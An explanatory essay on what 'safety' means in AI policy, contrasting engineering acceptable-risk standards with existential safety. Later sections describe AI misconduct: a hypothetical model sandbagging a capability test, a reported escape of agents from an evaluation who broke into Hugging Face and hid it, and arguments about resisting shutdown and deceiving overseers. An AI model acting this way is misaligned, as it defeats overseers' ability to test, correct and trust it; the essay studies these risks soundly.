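# What "safety" means in AI policy: physical and health safety versus existential safety

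## One word with several meanings

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, the word "safety" has several meanings. Engineers and product regulators use it for physical safety, an acceptably low risk of harm to life, health, property or the environment. Many researchers who study advanced AI use it for existential safety, preventing such systems from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some officials and campaigners also apply the word to discrimination, privacy and mental health. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of the US National Science Foundation, sorts the participants' definitions into three groups and notes that there is no single concise definition.

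Governments have taken up the phrase "AI safety", but a system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. Wang (2024) makes this point in *Contesting AI Safety* by comparing two American texts. One is the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper (White House, *About this Document*) whose first principle is "safe and effective systems". The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems* says developers should test a system under conditions close to those of real use, compare it with the human procedure it would replace, keep monitoring it and let independent evaluators in. The failures it lists are mostly everyday ones. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis that performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. A social media platform's moderation software silenced Black users who had quoted racist messages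 to criticise them.

Wang's other text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024), which the governor vetoed. The bill covered only very large models and only "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Suppose that a company runs its moderation on a model large enough to fall under SB 1047, and that the model silences the same users. The system is unsafe by the Blueprint's standard, but SB 1047 gives no grounds for objecting to it, because nobody has died and no power grid has failed. Wang holds that the reverse is also possible, and that a model which follows the Blueprint could still cause critical harm. This second claim is less clear-cut, because the Blueprint's list of risks includes "purposeful misuse", and a strict reader could fault a company that never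 asked whether its chatbot would help someone attack a power grid. Still, the White House told developers to concentrate on risks to people's "rights, opportunities, or access" and to test in the setting where they mean to use the system, and a careful company could do both without ever checking whether its model could help someone make a cyberweapon.

### The basic vocabulary

Some of the confusion comes from related words, though these have fairly settled definitions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a dangerous event occurs, and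 whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. For example, if the hazard is a wet floor and the harm is a broken hip, the risk depends on how many people cross the floor, how often they slip and how badly they fall.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines risk in almost the same words. Its glossary has no entry for harm, but its chapters on risk extend to labour markets and human autonomy, which the standards bodies' definition of harm would leave out. Two people can therefore agree on what risk is and still disagree about whether a system is safe, because they count different things as harm.

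*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues widen this to human "intentions, values, or norms", which may belong to a developer, a user, a community or society. An aligned system can still be unsafe, as when a model faithfully helps a criminal user write malicious software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a related argument from safety engineering: a system can meet a well-intentioned specification and still do damage, so showing that it does what its makers wanted does not replace safety measures.

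*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's ability to direct, correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe a narrower scenario, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. If a developer loses control of its systems for a weekend and then shuts them down, the episode meets only the broader definition.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm short of extinction, and *existential risk* is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing control of the future. Writers often treat the two as the same. Wang describes SB 1047 as concerned with existential risks, including human extinction, but the bill's definition of critical harm sets a catastrophic threshold and does not mention extinction. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because "most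 capable" is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers usually go by the computing power used in training instead. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

Philosophers of language call a word *ambiguous* if it has several distinct meanings and *vague* if one meaning has unclear borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of an ambiguous word and "is bald" as an example of a vague phrase. Someone drafting a rule can resolve vagueness with a number, as a legislature could by setting how many hairs a man must have to not count as bald. But a number can't settle whether a sign reading "no bats" refers to the animal or to sports equipment, so the drafter has to choose a meaning.

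A word can also be merely *general*. "Uncle" covers a mother's brother and a father's brother without having two meanings. Most words combine these properties. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "child", which is ambiguous between "offspring" and "immature offspring", vague about where immaturity ends, and general because it covers both boys and girls.

"Safety" is vague, since people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. It is harder to say whether the word is also ambiguous or only general. It may just mean protection from harm, with physical and existential safety as two kinds, as "uncle" covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, favour a concept of roughly this breadth for the research field, although they find that researchers often use the phrase "AI safety" more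 narrowly. However, the moderation model above is safe by one standard and unsafe by the other, whereas nobody can truthfully deny that a mother's brother is an uncle on the grounds that he isn't a father's brother. This difference suggests that "safety" is ambiguous, but not conclusively, because a general word whose standard shifts with context could behave in the same way.

"Safety" is probably an example of what linguists call polysemy, in which one word has several closely related meanings. Similarly, the International Electrotechnical Commission observes in a note to the *safety* entry in its vocabulary, Electropedia, that the definition changes gradually in compounds such as "product safety" and completely in others, such as "safety belt". "AI safety" is another compound, and it has no agreed meaning yet.

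### Four questions

The meanings of "safety" differ in who or what is harmed, how severe the harm is, what causes it, and what evidence would show that a system is safe.

The standards bodies define safety in terms of harm to people, their property and the environment. The Blueprint adds harm to people's rights and opportunities. Existential safety concerns humanity as a whole, which critics find too abstract. Wang recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 whether deepfake photographs from an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they threaten. Wang interprets this as asking whose safety the summit was about.

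Harms range in severity from one person's bruise to human extinction, and most of the words for levels of severity are vague. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe catastrophic risks as "risks of large-scale harm", which leaves open how large the harm must be. SB 1047 set a figure of $500 million for damage but gave no figure for "mass casualties" in the same clause.

A system can cause harm because it malfunctions, because people misuse it, or because it pursues goals that nobody gave it. Misuse belongs to the older senses of safety as well as the newer, AI-specific ones, since standards bodies already expect designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The main disagreement is about systems with their own goals. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and they place loss of control under malfunctions.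 This is reasonable, since a system with unintended goals is not operating as its developer intended. But such a system might also behave differently when it is being watched, which an ordinary faulty part would not do, and that is reason enough to treat the third cause separately.

Physical safety can often be judged from past records, and the NSF workshop's report mentions miles driven without an accident as one measure. Nobody can gather such statistics on human extinction, so developers have to argue from tests, sometimes in the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. People disagree about how much these tests can show. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that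 many researchers doubt that watching a model's behaviour can ever be enough, partly because the model might deceive its observers. These researchers want to examine its internal workings as well.

### A robot arm and a deceptive model

Take a worker who steps into a robot's enclosure to clear a jam. The arm starts up and breaks the worker's wrist.

All four questions are easy to answer. One person has suffered a serious but limited injury. The cause is a malfunction, or misuse if the worker had propped open a gate that should have stopped the machine. Such misuse is foreseeable because jams happen and people in a hurry prop gates open. As for evidence, an inspector can check whether the designers limited the arm's force, and whether guards and an emergency stop were in place and worked when tested. A researcher in existential safety would have little to add, because the arm threatens nobody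 beyond its reach.

Suppose a developer tests whether a new language model can write software for cyberattacks. The model can, but it deliberately does badly so that the developer will not restrict it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The developer discovers the deception before release, and nobody is hurt.

In this case, a model cheated on a test and nobody was hurt. The cause was not misuse, and it was a malfunction only in the stretched sense that Bengio and colleagues allow. But once a model has cheated on one test, its good results on others are weaker evidence, including results that had seemed to establish that it was harmless. For someone worried about loss of control, this is a grave finding, even though the model has no record of injuring anyone.

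Existing vocabulary can describe both cases. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates "AI incidents", in which actual harm occurs, from "AI hazards", which are potential dangers. The broken wrist is an incident and the sandbagging is a hazard. An authority that collected only reports of injuries would miss the model's sandbagging, while one that looked only for signs of lost control would miss the robot arm.

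Something close to the invented case of the deceptive model has already happened. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a research briefing for the British parliament, describes how agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their environment during an internal evaluation. Once online, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a parliamentary committee's letter to the AI minister, dates the escape to July 2026. This case is less clear-cut than the invented one, because a break-in wrongs another company even if it injures no one. It counts as "loss of control" in the looser sense but, on Rough's account, was not an accident in any ordinary sense.

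### One heading for bias, misuse and extinction

Rough's briefing, which the House of Commons Library published on 12 October 2026, also shows how much the phrase still covers. Rough defines AI safety broadly, as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI, and cites the UK government's interpretation of it as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate". The briefing's single heading "AI risks and harms" covers a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic groups, criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or to engineer a virus, and a hypothetical superintelligence that could threaten humanity's existence.

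It makes sense for an introduction for members of parliament (MPs) to cover all of this, and Rough tells them that the concept is unsettled. But the government's wording leaves the four questions largely open. It does not specify who might suffer harm or how severe the harm must be. It lists accident and intent as causes, but a system that pursues its own goals fits neither comfortably, because no person meant the harm and the system did not simply break. The wording also sets no standard of evidence. Rough reports a split on that point between researchers who test a model's reliability before release and others who think safety depends on where and how people use it.

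Rough cites *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the engineering charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. It describes a continuing dispute over whether "safety" refers to present harms to society or to future existential risks. *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* (Jaipragas, 2026), in the Straits Times, covers the same range, listing scenarios from mass unemployment to human extinction.

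MPs talked past one another about AI safety in a Commons debate on 10 December 2025. According to the transcript, *AI Safety Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the member who opened the debate took the term to mean the possibility that AI systems could directly harm or kill people, and thanked a writer whose book covers superintelligence and extinction for help in preparing. Another speaker raised children's safety and chatbots that promote suicide and self-harm, and asked whether the Online Safety Act covers them. Closing a loophole in that Act might protect children from these chatbots, but it would not address the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

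## Safety as an acceptable risk of injury or damage

Engineers define safety in terms of risk. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a book that came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences, William Lowrance gave an influential definition: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Mitcham quotes this definition in the encyclopedia entry *Risk and Safety* and describes the arguments that followed.

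Standards bodies have kept Lowrance's idea but changed the wording. ISO/IEC first defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" and now define it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) uses nearly the same definition in IEC 61508, its standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk".

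The standards differ more over what counts as damage. The ISO/IEC guide counts damage to property or the environment even if no one is hurt. IEC (2004), in a basic guide to IEC 61508, counts such damage only if it leads to people being hurt. According to O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications*, ISO 26262 defines harm as damage to persons. A driverless truck that destroys an empty shed has caused harm under the ISO/IEC guide but not under ISO 26262.

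### Who decides what is acceptable

Under any of these definitions, a safe product can still hurt someone. ISO/IEC observe that every product carries some hazard, but that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise standards writers to drop the words "safe" and "safety" where they add nothing and to name the purpose instead. For example, a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet", and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering".

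If safety means acceptable risk, someone must decide which risks are acceptable. AIP's *Public safety*, a September 1976 editorial on Lowrance's book in the American Institute of Physics magazine Physics Today, argued that scientists can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether something is safe. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whom Mitcham cites, added that people need adequate knowledge to make this judgement. Langdon Winner objected to the whole approach, arguing that older campaigns had tried to get rid of a danger, but once the aim became acceptable risk, the work turned into "studying, weighing, comparing, and judging" with no consensus in sight. Winner has a point about delay, since a factory owner can dispute risk estimates for years instead of fitting a guard to a machine. But a rule that required the removal of every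 hazard would also ban useful equipment that carries some risk, such as ladders.

ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", and also allow for cost and fitness for purpose. Some regulators turn these values into numbers. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets guideline limits for the yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears it for society's benefit, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions. Anything in between is tolerable only if whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

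Public concern can override these numbers. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. The historic risk of such deaths was low, and HSE notes that governments normally reserve licensing for activities that could endanger many people, such as storing explosives. The government still introduced licences for adventure activities after a public consultation. The numerical limits originated in a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, told HSE that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, challenges the idea that a risk can be too small to matter. Fischhoff argues that acceptability depends on the technology's benefits and on the views of everyone it may expose to risk.

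### A property of the whole system

IEC maintains that nobody can determine safety without looking at the whole system and its surroundings. Consider an electric motor that might overheat. A manufacturer can wrap the windings in heat-resistant insulation, or fit a sensor that cuts the power in time. Both protect against the same hazard, but the sensor protects people only if it responds correctly, and IEC's term for this kind of protection is *functional safety*. (The EU AI Act has a related term, "safety component".)

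Habli (2024) argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that the safety of an AI diagnostic tool depends partly on whether doctors can spot its biases and whether the hospital uses it to make up for a staff shortage. The same software could therefore be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another.

### From a hazard to a safety case

For a pressure vessel in a factory, the procedure that ISO/IEC recommend begins by identifying who will use the vessel or work near it, and how they will use it, including foreseeable misuse such as overfilling it to save time. The engineer then lists the hazards at each stage of the vessel's life, from installation to disposal. One hazard is that the vessel bursts and kills the worker on duty.

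The next step is to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. IEC (2022), in an overview of IEC 61508, gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years if nothing prevented it. If the vessel is that dangerous and the same worker is always beside it, that worker's risk of death is about 1 in 10 a year, a hundred times the limit HSE suggests.

The engineer therefore has to reduce the risk, and ISO/IEC rank the options. The first is to change the design, for example by lowering the working pressure, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The second is to add guards or protective devices, and the last is to give users information. If a new design doesn't solve the problem, the engineer can add a relief valve. IEC describes one that must open within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar.

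IEC 61508 grades a protective function like this by how much it must reduce the risk. The four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), each cover a tenfold range of risk reduction. The table applies them to the worker beside the vessel.

| Protection | Risk divided by | Worker's risk of death per year | Compared with HSE's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valve | 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 times the limit |
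| Valve at SIL 1 | 80 | 1 in 800 | Slightly above the limit |
| Valve at SIL 2 | 150 | 1 in 1,500 | Tolerable, if further cuts are impracticable |
| Top of SIL 4 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Edge of broadly acceptable |

IEC uses the factor of 80 to illustrate risk reduction and specifies the factor of 150 for its relief valve. Only the factor of 150 brings this worker's risk under the limit. However, each worker's risk also depends on the staff rota. If three workers share the shifts equally, a factor of 80 leaves each of them with a risk of 1 in 2,400, well inside the limit, although the factory should expect just as many deaths as before. Limits on individual risk don't capture the expected number of deaths, and HSE has a separate guideline for disasters. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1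 in 5,000 a year.

The engineer must also check that the remedy doesn't create a new danger. For example, a valve might release steam across a walkway. If any risk is still too high, the engineer repeats the process.

Finally, the engineer has to justify the result to other people, often in a safety case. For the vessel, the main claim would be that no worker's yearly risk of death exceeds the limit. Supporting claims might be that the list of hazards is complete, the valve opens in time and somebody maintains it, with test results and inspection records as evidence. The case should also state its assumptions, including the estimate of one death in ten years. Habli values safety cases because this openness lets critics question the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

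Risk calculations based on failure rates work best for parts that wear out. IEC separates random hardware failures, such as a spring that corrodes, from systematic failures, such as a software error or a mistaken specification. Engineers can measure how often springs break, but a software error recurs whenever the conditions for it arise. In a study of 34 control system incidents, which IEC cites, a faulty specification was the main cause in 44% of cases, and more than 60% of the failures were built in before the system went into service. For software, engineers therefore rely on stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), not on a measured failure rate.

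O'Reilly explains that carmakers rate severity and probability separately instead of calculating a single figure for risk. They also rate *controllability*, which concerns whether the driver can prevent the harm. Together the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, which ISO uses to determine which requirements of ISO 26262 apply.

### The definition in American AI guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took its definition of safe AI from the same tradition. According to its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary 2023 risk management framework, an AI system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". NIST credits this wording to ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international vocabulary of trustworthiness. *Mitigating AI Risk*, the US Department of Homeland Security's guidelines for critical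 infrastructure, repeats the definition and adds that safety involves reducing the possibility of unexpected harms as well as the probability of expected ones.

NIST's definition does not mention acceptable risk. Read literally, it would make every car unsafe, since a moving car always puts someone in some danger. NIST presumably didn't intend this, because the same passage ranks risks by severity, gives priority to those that could kill or seriously injure people, and advises developers to learn from transport and healthcare. The words "under defined conditions" matter more in practice, because a developer who has not defined the conditions can't show that a system meets the definition.

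### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems with a long record that researchers can compare with a human one. In September 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published a comparison covering 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. If those 841 crashes are an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had roughly 1,025. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, but warns that the results depend on the method.

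In July 2026, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts it at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Even so, two separate analyses found a large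 overall difference, which is good evidence that these cars crash less than human drivers on average.

California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

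The freeway ban is consistent with the crash figures. ISO/IEC ask engineers to assess and reduce the risk from each hazard, so one dangerous behaviour is unacceptable even when the overall record is good. Construction workers are most at risk when a car drives into their work zone, but that risk barely affects an average over 271 million miles. HSE reasons similarly about domestic gas. In the late 1990s, the average risk to the British public was about 1 death per 1.5 million people a year, which was low enough to be broadly acceptable, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk.

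A restriction can also do harm. Some passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, they'll be in more danger. A regulator has to weigh this against the danger to road workers, and can't do so from the average crash rate alone.

The construction closure also shows a limit of ISO 26262. A car may drive into a closed road with every part working as designed, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) document *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase* places the normal performance of such systems outside that standard's scope. Engineers treat this problem separately, as the *safety of the intended functionality*. BSI's *Safety of the intended functionality* (2023) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" or foreseeable misuse. A car can have such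 an insufficiency without any fault, for instance if its designers never built it to recognise an unusual road closure. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* explains that ISO 26262's controllability rating also refers to a human driver, so a car without one always gets the worst score.

Koopman (2025) thinks "absence of unreasonable risk" is too low a standard, because it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled. Koopman compares such a car to food that isn't poisonous but may still not be edible.

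### Where general-purpose models strain the method

The engineering method needs a defined use, some knowledge of how the system can fail, and either failure data or estimates an engineer can defend. All of these are harder to obtain for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for almost any task.

Waymo could stop driving on freeways and continue in cities because its engineers can specify where a car may drive. An automated system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its designers built it for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no such domain, and that they have too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate their overall risk. Khlaaf notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Habli adds that developers of general-purpose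 AI often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose.

Engineers also cannot determine a model's failure modes from its design. Khlaaf notes that the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns, and that many techniques for checking ordinary software did not carry over to such models. Habli observes that a company that builds a product on another company's model may not have access to the model or its training data. Older technology had the same problem to a lesser degree. In 2004 the IEC already considered it impossible in practice to determine every failure mode of a complex electronic system.

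Failure data from one use of an AI system don't transfer well to another. An engineer can learn little from a chatbot's mistakes in customer service about the mistakes it would make in a hospital. Khlaaf's paper gives the example of a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and rates the likelihood as "occasional", which in that scheme means anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. That range is as wide as the gap between the unprotected pressure vessel and the limit for workers, so an engineer could hardly use it to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Conventional estimates can be poor as well. Mitcham reports that risk assessments of very complex, uncertain situations have usually been wrong by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that most of them predicted too few deaths.

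Safety engineers can reply that they have always had to deal with new systems with no record of failures. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) argues that engineers use safe design partly to cope with hazards that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. An engineer who can't estimate how often a chemical tank will leak can still build a wall around it. HSE likewise allows regulators to give more weight to the consequences of an accident when its likelihood is uncertain. If no control measure seems trustworthy, regulators can ban the activity, as Britain did with the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen.

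Khlaaf, who also distinguishes alignment from safety, recommends methods that examine the whole system. These include MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find dangers that arise when complicated parts interact. Khlaaf would apply them to a general-purpose model one application at a time, after defining the users, interfaces and other conditions of each use.

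This reply is convincing for a company that uses a model for a particular purpose. A factory that uses a language model to summarise maintenance records, for example, can keep the model away from the controls of the pressure vessel, have an engineer check each summary against the original record, and retain the relief valve in case the model and the engineer both miss something. The factory can make a reasonable safety case without knowing how often the model makes mistakes. The model's developer is in a harder position, because it sells the same model to thousands of other customers and doesn't know what most of them will connect it to. It can forbid some uses and test for some dangerous abilities, but it can't list the hazards of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

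## Safety as keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe

A list of hazards is even harder to complete if the system can find courses of action that its makers never considered. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about this decades before anyone worked in "AI safety". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He also worried that machines may act faster than people can follow. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and the unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before anyone thinks to stop production. Wiener warned that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

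### How the field got its name

The first researchers to organise around this problem used the term "Friendly AI", meaning a system that would be good for humanity, rather than "safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the institute at first meant to build advanced AI and only later turned to its dangers. Yudkowsky announced a chapter on AI and global risk as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI.

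The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the term in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), proposing friendliness as the top goal for a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence that cared only about making paperclips would resist any change to that goal and turn the Earth into paperclip factories. He still recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help against other threats such as nanotechnology weapons.

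The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) credits Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there, with coining "AI safety" in 2011, though the first use of such an ordinary phrase is hard to trace. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed a field called "AI Safety Engineering" to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI at or above a roughly human level of ability. They thought that a system smarter than people could get around any fixed rules, and that its designers therefore had to give it human-friendly values that it would keep as it improved itself.

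As a stopgap, Yampolskiy and Fox discussed sealing an AI in isolated hardware and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cancer cures, each of which would take three years to test, could ask which to try first. A wrong answer would waste three years, but it couldn't introduce a dangerous invention, because the scientist had devised both cures. Although they took the term "safety engineering" from an existing field, they wanted safety that was preferably "mathematically provable", rather than that field's standard of tolerable risk.

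*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering. In a post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper instead dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design of real systems. Its main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. An accident could happen because the designers gave the robot the wrong objective, because they knew the right objective but found it impractical to check often whether the robot was meeting it, or because the robot had the right objective but learned badly from limited data.

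"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" moved away from superintelligence but covered some of the same problems. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, for much the same reason that Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker destroys the Earth. In both cases, the objective specifies one goal and gives no weight to anything else.

Because "AI safety" had come to cover accidents as minor as a broken vase as well as human extinction, some researchers wanted a separate name for preventing extinction. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) called it "existential safety". They focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They thought no AI system then in use posed a risk on that scale, but warned that a safety technique that worked on existing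 systems and failed on more capable ones could create false confidence.

In a separate essay, Critch defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. Critch used "AI safety" as a broader term, covering self-driving cars as well as superintelligence, and complained that some blogs treated "AI safety", "alignment" and "existential safety" as almost interchangeable.

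### How researchers use the words now

Critch's distinction has been only partly adopted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) uses the term "AI existential safety" and includes any catastrophe that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, even if people survive. Elsewhere, "AI safety" still covers both existential and other risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found a broad range of concerns under that term, although recent public discussion had narrowed to existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found a similar narrowing in researchers' own usage.

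The meaning of "accident" has also changed. Amodei and colleagues (2016) count it as an accident when a robot games its reward, because its designers chose a bad objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for harm that people or AI systems cause without realising it, and classes systems that "knowingly act against developer intent" under misalignment. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that some authors also include malicious use in AI safety, which the 2016 paper had left to the neighbouring field of security.

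*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives some idea of how separate the two research communities are. Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords to classify them as safety, ethics or mixed. Only 9.5% were mixed, and 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. The division is less sharp than those figures suggest, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record.

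The case for treating catastrophe as a safety problem rests on three claims: capable AI agents may acquire goals nobody intended, gaining resources and resisting correction would help them achieve most such goals, and the result could be impossible to undo.

### Unintended goals

Burden et al. describe two ways a system could end up with the wrong goal. Developers usually train a system on a measurable substitute for what they want, such as users' approval of its answers. A capable enough system could raise its approval score by fooling users. Even if the measure were perfect, the system might learn some other goal that happened to produce good behaviour during training, and pursue it after release.

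Greater intelligence would not necessarily make an AI safer. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, an idea known as the *orthogonality thesis*.

One objection is that advanced AI need not have goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, proposed that it could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. Burden et al. reply that general agents would probably be more commercially useful, so companies would build them anyway. As they predicted, companies now run general-purpose models as agents, including the ones that escaped from an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

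Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whose criticisms Burden et al. discuss, raises the stronger objection that developers may be unable to build a highly capable system that badly misunderstands its instructions, because understanding what people mean is part of being intelligent. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. Yampolskiy and Fox made this point about machines that predict human moral judgements, since a correct prediction is no evidence of a motive to behave morally.

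The Hugging Face break-in gives them some support. The agents tried to hide what they had done, which suggests the model could predict that people would object. But one episode can't show whether the model had a lasting goal of its own or had only found a shortcut to doing well in the evaluation.

### Resources and resistance

A system can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and it can achieve most goals more easily with more money, computers or energy. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro therefore predicted that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom called this tendency *instrumental convergence*.

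Giving an advanced AI a modest goal may not prevent catastrophe. Burden et al. retell Bostrom's example of a system that must make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. The system can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

An off switch is also difficult to design. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and colleagues on a system that assigns a value to its own shutdown. If the value is too low, the system will resist shutdown, and if it is too high, the system will try to get its operators to shut it down. If the designers make the system exactly indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large gambles, because it can force a shutdown whenever a gamble turns out badly.

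Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence, *empowerment*, is based on how much information an agent's actions can carry into the future state of the world. But it doesn't reflect the size of the effects, so an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million homes scores one bit. The penalty could also lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

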